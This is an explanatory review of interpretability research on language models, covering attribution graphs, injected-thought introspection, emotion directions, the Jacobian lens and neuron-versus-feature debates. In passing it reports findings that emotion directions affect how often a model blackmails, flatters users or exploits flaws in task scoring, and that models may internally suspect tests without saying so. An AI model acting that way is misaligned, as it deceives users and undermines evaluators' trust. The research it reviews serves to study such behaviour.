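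The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers then tested the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the predicted city.

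Some of the other checks are weaker. When the researchers alter a feature, they hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Beyond that layer, a chain of effects in the graph may not exist in the original model, a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

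Lindsey and colleagues found planning in the same way. Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, either the transcoder missed the features or Haiku didn't plan.

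They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The error terms have no interpretation. The graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it worked by directing attention. By July 2025, according to Anthropic's research index, the company's researchers had a method for adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and a toy model of how transcoders can be unfaithful.

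### Asking a model what it notices

Language models are trained on many descriptions of inner life, so a fluent answer to "What are you thinking about?" proves little about what is happening inside the model. In an October 2025 paper, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into the model's internal activations and checking whether its answer matched that concept.

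To get a vector for a concept, he recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. He then added the vector to the model's activations during a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. Nothing in the text mentioned the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named it in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

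To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before it named the concept, and it almost never said this when Lindsey had injected nothing. This counts against the simpler explanation that adding a vector for bread just makes a model more likely to say "bread" in any context. Lindsey described the ability as unreliable and narrow, and did not claim that the model has experiences. The experiment shows that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, but it doesn't identify the parts of the model that detect the injected concept.

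### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated what underlies the apparent emotions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. They also removed from each direction the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

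To test whether these directions only track emotional vocabulary, the researchers changed only the number in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." Activity along the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

They also tested the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between every pair and converting the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities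 by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. A chess player rated 212 points above an opponent would expect to win about three-quarters of the points.

Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (0.85). That pattern is harder to explain as random disruption than a single success would be. It's unclear from the scores alone whether steering changes what the model favours or how it reads an activity's description. Sofroniew and colleagues investigate the second possibility in an appendix.

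They conclude that these representations influence the model's behaviour, including how often it blackmails, flatters users or exploits flaws in the scoring of a task. They call this "functional emotions" and say it doesn't imply subjective experience. They found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in the activations, since the directions track whichever emotion matters for the current passage. They add that the same procedure could extract many other concepts, so emotions have no special status. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, observes that researchers can inspect every component of such a model, but "the principles of their collective function are unclear".

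### The Jacobian lens

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar function in Claude. They take no position on whether such a workspace involves experience. Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say.

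Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The later layers pass the change on, and the numbers at the final layer shift a little. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. On one prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is using that word for at the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand prompts, over every position *t* in each, and over every position *t′* from there onwards:

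$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers in the residual stream and *ℓ* is the layer. The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the list and turn it into a probability for each token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

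*W* is the matrix that the model uses to score its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the last steps directly. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different form. Another method, the tuned lens, learns a matrix that predicts the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. The lens also listed words for a bug in code the model was reading, and for the function of a protein when the prompt gave only its sequence.

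Each token has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

### Testing the workspace

To test whether the model uses the concepts the lens lists, the researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed along two tokens' directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8. After they swapped the "spider" and "ant" amounts, it answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

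Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17%, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first. This is some evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", which would let the exchange change the answer directly rather than through the animal.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-step prompts, they built a direction without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space usually made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering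 the J-space at later layers.

They repeated the injected-thought experiment, again splitting each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Injecting the J-space part produced nearly as many correct reports as injecting the lens's own directions, while injecting the remainder produced few. This narrows down where in the activations a reportable concept is represented, which Lindsey's original experiment left open.

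Some of the most informative interventions are those that fail to change the model's behaviour. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representation. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the first depended on it. A word in the readout is therefore a candidate cause that researchers still have to test for each behaviour.

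Removing the ten strongest directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. With the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning and can do routine processing without it. They admit they can't predict which tasks will need it, which weakens the distinction. If a task counts as routine because the model can still do it after the ablation, that result can't also confirm the theory.

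The evidence for a shared workspace that serves many processes is more mixed. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital or language is. The correct answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Numbers may bypass the workspace, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

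The lens can only identify concepts that fit in one token. It lists these concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how a concept gets into the J-space. They warn against assuming that every dangerous plan would appear there, since a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the J-space.

### Reviews, replications and a revised lens

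Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory of the global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues themselves list differences. For example, they found no clearly separate specialised processors in the model, and information passes through its layers only once, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops.

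In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the case for some kind of working memory strong. He considers whether a model might find the capital of the country that makes champagne without first identifying France, by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities to reach Paris in a single step. He thinks the difference in timing between exchanging the country and exchanging the answer makes this unlikely, although in his own replication the two exchanges worked about equally well for some prompts. He also points out that the lens identifies variables but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. He recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and is less confident about using it to confirm them.

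Nanda's team reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. A LessWrong post titled *J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even when the sample was increased from 30 text sequences to 150. Since Nanda's team succeeded with fewer prompts, the sample size is probably not the reason. GPT-2 may be too small to have a workspace, or the lens may depend on something else about newer models. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and say they don't know how the workspace changes with size.

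Other researchers soon improved the lens. *R-lens* changed how the derivatives are calculated, because the original readouts were often noisy in early layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that the averaging also adds noise, because the original lens gives every position in the text equal weight even though some contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the Jacobians, mostly by discarding those from groups that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious tokens.

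They report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version. They present it as an extension, withdraw none of the July results, and ask readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. If the original directions were noisy, some of the earlier exchanges that didn't work may have failed because of the older lens, and a concept's absence from an old readout is weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

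### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to write paragraphs about an activation.

Their method uses two models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. They then reward the first model for descriptions from which the second can reconstruct the activation accurately, and train the second to get better at reconstruction. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

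$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared error of the reconstruction *ĥ*. The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The systems score about 0.3–0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 once finished.

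This score doesn't measure whether the sentences are true. The reconstruction goal doesn't require the description to be readable or to relate to the activation's content, and two models trained together could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial training, and on a penalty for drifting too far from it, to keep the text meaningful. Variance is also a poor guide to importance. In the workspace experiments, a small share of a direction's variance carried most of its effect on the answer, so a description could support a good reconstruction and still omit what most affected the answer.

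The descriptions contain false statements. One might say, for example, that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. A reader can catch an error about the passage by checking the passage itself, but a false statement about what the model suspects or intends is harder to catch because there is no text to check it against.

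So the researchers test some descriptions by intervention. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

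The researchers test other claims by varying the input. Some descriptions say that the model suspects a test when its reply gives no sign of this. Such statements appeared more often for test transcripts than for real conversations. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports them for 26% of problems on one coding test and under 1% of real conversations. They also became less frequent when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This shows that the descriptions respond to something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it doesn't establish that "suspects a test" is the right name for it.

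Different instruments can also give conflicting results. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions indicated that it had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the same transcript and found no specifically Russian tokens at those early positions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so it didn't need that cue. But this result doesn't establish what the model had represented at the first words.

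### Work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have published less about the internals of their largest models. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximations, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out much of what GPT-4 was using. OpenAI has since reported features linked to a model's persona. In late 2025, its researchers also trained small transformers with nearly all their connections set to zero, which makes single neurons easier to interpret. They found compact circuits in these models, including one that closes a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark. These models are far less capable than commercial ones.

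Google DeepMind has put more effort into tools for models that anyone can download. Its Gemma Scope collection, also from 2024, contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Nanda wrote in his review that the Jacobian lens seemed worth replicating on Gemini, the company's commercial model.

### How far the findings reach

The introspection result is near the descriptive end of Craver's scale from description to mechanism. It connects an injected concept to a report but identifies almost none of the steps between them. The emotion study is a mechanism sketch. It identifies a direction that affects the model's choices, but "influences" is a filler term until someone finds what uses the direction and how that changes the output. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder is a hypothesis that could belong anywhere on the scale, depending on its content and how well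 other experiments support it.

The account of Dallas, Texas and Austin goes further. It names parts, puts them in order and correctly predicts the effects of several interventions, so it is probably a true outline of the mechanism for that one prompt. It is only an outline because it takes the attention patterns as given and summarises a large graph in a few hand-drawn groups.

The workspace study comes equally close in its arithmetic example. Gurnee and colleagues used lens directions to build an attribution graph for the same sum on Sonnet 4.5. In the graph, 42 receives input from 21 and from "doubled", which suggests that the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. When they replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the model answered 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also favoured 70, but replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because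 the model had different operations left to perform on 63 in each case. However, the first addition happened outside the graph, and most of the influence on the answer passed through unnamed nodes. The workspace also remains a sketch of how Claude reasons in general, since nobody knows what selects its contents.

Outsiders can repeat these methods more easily than they can repeat the findings. *Jacobian Lens*, a page on Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for several downloadable models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and finished autoencoders for open models through Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Lin and Chanin (2026) invited others to contribute there in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. With these tools, a researcher can test whether Qwen has a workspace. Finding one makes Anthropic's account of Claude more plausible, and failing to find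 one in GPT-2 hardly counts against it, but neither result checks a measurement made on Claude.

That requires Claude's weights or activations, which Anthropic keeps private. Readers can explore the published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't make new ones, try a different transcoder, or examine the three quarters of prompts for which the method gave no satisfying result. Nor can they rerun the emotion steering with another set of activities. Usually, an outsider can at most suggest an experiment and rely on Anthropic to run it. Dehaene and Naccache worked this way in May and June 2026, exchanging questions and results with Lindsey over several rounds, and they write that Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

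## Choosing the parts that an explanation refers to

Researchers who studied Claude divided it into parts in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues used the features of a transcoder, Sofroniew and colleagues used one direction for each emotion word, and Gurnee and colleagues used one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If Lindsey and colleagues had traced the question about Dallas through neurons, their graph would have had different nodes, and perhaps none that anyone would label "Texas".

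A mechanistic explanation has to divide a network into parts, because it must specify what each part does. A poor division can hide a mechanism even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a biologist divided a human body into one-centimetre cubes and recorded everything that happened in each. The heart would take up hundreds of cubes, many cubes would contain pieces of two organs, and a list of what each cube does would be accurate but nearly useless. A network's design supplies some obvious boundaries, such as those between neurons or attention heads, but the network's learned computation may not follow them.

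Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. They think researchers tend to start with one kind of part, get promising results, and assume it is the right kind for the behaviour. One remedy is to state the behaviour precisely enough to tell what sort of organisation an explanation has to capture. Another is to look at neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds only to faces can test whether the other neurons carry the same information without it. If the finding is instead a pattern across thousands of neurons, the researcher can test whether a handful would be enough.

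Such checks sometimes support treating single neurons as the parts and sometimes don't. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read details of a task from the combined activity of many cells after leaving out every cell that was selective on its own. But single neurons were a reasonable choice for the image generator in which Bau and colleagues switched off the neurons for trees.

### From single neurons to shapes

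The neuron is the smallest of the main candidates. In many current language models, a neuron computes its activation *a* as follows:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and *g* and *u* are lists of learned weights. The function SiLU returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly the input itself for large positive ones, so it acts as a gate. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, *w*, by *a* and adds the result to the residual stream. Because *a* can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

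A sparse-autoencoder feature is also a direction, but it can involve every neuron in a layer. A subspace is a set of directions, such as all the directions in a plane. The refusal direction is a subspace with one dimension.

Other candidates involve the geometry of activity across many neurons. Suppose a model stored the days of the week as seven points around a circle. Counting three days on from Tuesday would then mean moving three-sevenths of the way around the circle. A researcher who studied one neuron at a time might find one neuron that responds to Monday and Tuesday and another that responds to Thursday, and never notice the circle.

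### The case against neurons

For several years, most researchers chose features because neurons looked hopeless to interpret. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses to introduce the concept of polysemantic neurons. Neurons in language models looked worse, as Nick Cammarata recalled in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023, he and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and could interpret about 1.7% of them by their most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons from a one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

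Superposition explained these failures and suggested a remedy. If a model stores features in overlapping directions but only a few are active at once, researchers can in principle work out which few produced a given activation. Anthropic's researchers considered training models without superposition, and also dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. They used dictionary learning to separate a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human rater gave the features much higher scores than the neurons.

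Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. A layer could have two neurons and two features, one for cats and one for cars. Cats raise both neurons' activations by 1, while cars raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both things, but there are as many neurons as features and the two feature directions are at right angles, so the layer doesn't use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Nanda making the same point, that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but not the other way round. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had nevertheless called agreement with observed polysemanticity the best validation of their toy models.

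### Why two dictionaries can disagree

In a sparse autoencoder's sum for an activation *h*, each direction *d* is multiplied by the activation *f* of its feature. There are usually more features than numbers in *h*, so infinitely many sums would give the same result. A common way to choose between them is to train the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

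The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features. The researchers set the penalty's weight, *λ*, and the number of features.

A dictionary's size and its penalty on total activation affect which features it contains. Suppose a model has one direction for "red" and another for "square", both of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary could describe a red square with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could use a single "red square" feature along the diagonal, with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, even though the model represents colour and shape separately. A small dictionary has too few features to cover every combination of colour and shape, so it will probably keep the general ones. In a larger dictionary, "red" may split into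 "red square", "red circle" and so on, which researchers call feature splitting.

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because each training run starts from different random numbers. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues' conclusion that features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and they call features underdetermined as mechanisms. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found in 2026 that individual features may be unstable between training runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is therefore more likely than a single feature to belong to the model rather than to the dictionary. But a subspace is a coarser part, so two runs that produce the same plane may still give different results about which directions within it matter.

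None of this invalidates the experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento", because the researchers changed the model's own activations. But another dictionary might have divided "Texas" into several features or merged it with something else, so the number of parts in the graph depends partly on how the researchers trained the transcoder.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata helped make the case against neurons as a co-author of *Zoom In*. He now works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, and argues in his essay that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he re-examined the most famous neuron and found that it responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts contain this shape, as do fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes usually suppress the neuron.

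Cammarata says the tools of 2020 hid this resemblance. One such tool is a program that generates pictures to excite a neuron as much as possible. InceptionV1's training data contain so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur can appear in these pictures whatever the neuron detects, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account. Cammarata restricted the program to pictures that produce activity close to what real photographs produce, and also studied what suppressed the neuron.

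"V shape" is a better description than "cats or cars" because it covers more images and fits the shapes that suppress the neuron. But someone still chose it after looking at the pictures. A harder test would be to use artificial images, as researchers did with the curve detectors, containing V shapes that aren't part of any animal, vehicle or flame.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit in which a car signal appeared to spread over neurons for dogs. He now thinks these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and has symmetrical sides, as both cars and dogs do in many photographs. If the network were storing the car signal in these neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combination, and he writes that none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this type. His correction removes the best-known natural example of superposition, but it can't show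 that superposition is absent from networks that nobody has examined this way. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, had meanwhile trained sparse autoencoders on the same model's early layers, so even this small, old network has competing lists of parts.

### How one neuron might come to respond to many things

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting something narrow and then adds triggers related to ones it already has. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers would think they were unrelated.

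Under recursive generalisation, each of a neuron's triggers should be linked to an earlier one, and a researcher could follow the links. Researchers can't rely on such links under superposition, because the triggers need not have anything in common, so a researcher who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others.

The idea may explain too much. 雷峰网 illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. With that many steps, a person could connect almost any two things. The hypothesis is testable because the links should appear in order during training, with "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

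He also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to DeepTech深科技, neurons that had each detected curves at one angle were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than random mixtures. In the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, superposition appeared when each feature was rare. Curves are in nearly every photograph, so shrinking a layer whose features seldom occur would be a stronger test.

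Much of the difficulty of interpreting neurons in InceptionV1's later layers seems to come from its architecture. When Cammarata trained a vision network with a more modern architecture on the same data and at about the same size, he could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none in InceptionV1's. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

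### What the 90 percent estimate measures

The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. DeepTech深科技 warns against comparing these figures with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and criteria all differed.

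The percentage depends heavily on the criteria. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that counts as one job depends on how weak an activation a researcher includes and how broadly they define a topic. The team's tool also looked only at the preceding text, so it credited this neuron with unrelated jobs when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata calls the percentage a rough pointer and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without a number.

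A description is more convincing if it predicts something. In one test, AI agents used the written descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to compose passages that should activate each neuron, and passages on similar subjects that should not. DeepTech深科技 reports that, for the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. So most of these descriptions were at least partly right about when a neuron becomes active, though a neuron may have other triggers that its description leaves out.

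### Counting the neurons a model needs

Cammarata and four colleagues published more detailed measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts at each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

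They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation they took part in, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach avoids some arguments about whether two topics are really one, because it groups activations by what activates the neuron within the network and what uses its output. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

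Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions a topic as specific as Colorado. The researchers found stronger evidence when they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also compared neurons with random directions. This check was necessary because common methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

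The figure of 2.9% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was still about twenty times higher.

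| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, 286,000 would be far too many for anyone to read to understand the choice of one token. By this measure, the task gets harder as models grow, although larger models use their neurons more sparingly. A particular behaviour may involve far fewer neurons than the whole prediction does. Some months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of parts as autoencoder features, and they traced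 circuits directly through the neurons.

inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% share itself. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. Once its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original procedure, or 12% if all of them compete in a single ranking. The router is another complication. If it sent only recipes to a certain expert, every neuron there would look like a specialist in cooking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The routing in Goodfire's model depends much less on which token it is handling, so the same may not be true there, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked. A test of the 90% estimate is also still to come.

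An explanation may also depend on which texts researchers use. testingthewaters asked Goodfire which texts its collection contained, and proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on malicious requests designed to get around the model's training. A neuron that is about Colorado in ordinary prose may do something else on these texts, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

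### Objections to the essay

The first objections came within days of the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several that MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports in a headline that Nanda thinks the claim "stretches 'readable' too far".

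Potts's first complaint was fair when he made it. Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis, and the measurements in the companion paper appeared three weeks later. Potts's second complaint is harder to answer. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center similarly wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, since someone could label nearly every neuron in a model without knowing how the neurons together produce a single answer.

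Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the essay was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. If they matter a great deal, as in the example of the days on a circle, even a correct description of every neuron would use the wrong parts for some explanations.

On present evidence, researchers gave up on neurons too early. Everyone studying a model has the same neurons, whereas a dictionary depends on its size, its penalty and its random start. 雷峰网 also reports Cammarata's finding that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. Anthropic's blind comparison in 2023 suggested the reverse, although it concerned a different network. The case against superposition is much stronger for InceptionV1 than for large language models. For language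 models, the published results show that many neurons have coherent roles, but they don't show that overlapping features are rare.

### What a label leaves out

An accurate label for a part, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the network uses that part. Hu and colleagues cite a similar gap in human vision, where neuroscientists can decode the category of the object a person is viewing from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

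A label for what activates a neuron doesn't reveal what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects look unrelated, and an automatic description of the neuron's triggers doesn't mention what they have in common. In both cases, the neuron raises the score of "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

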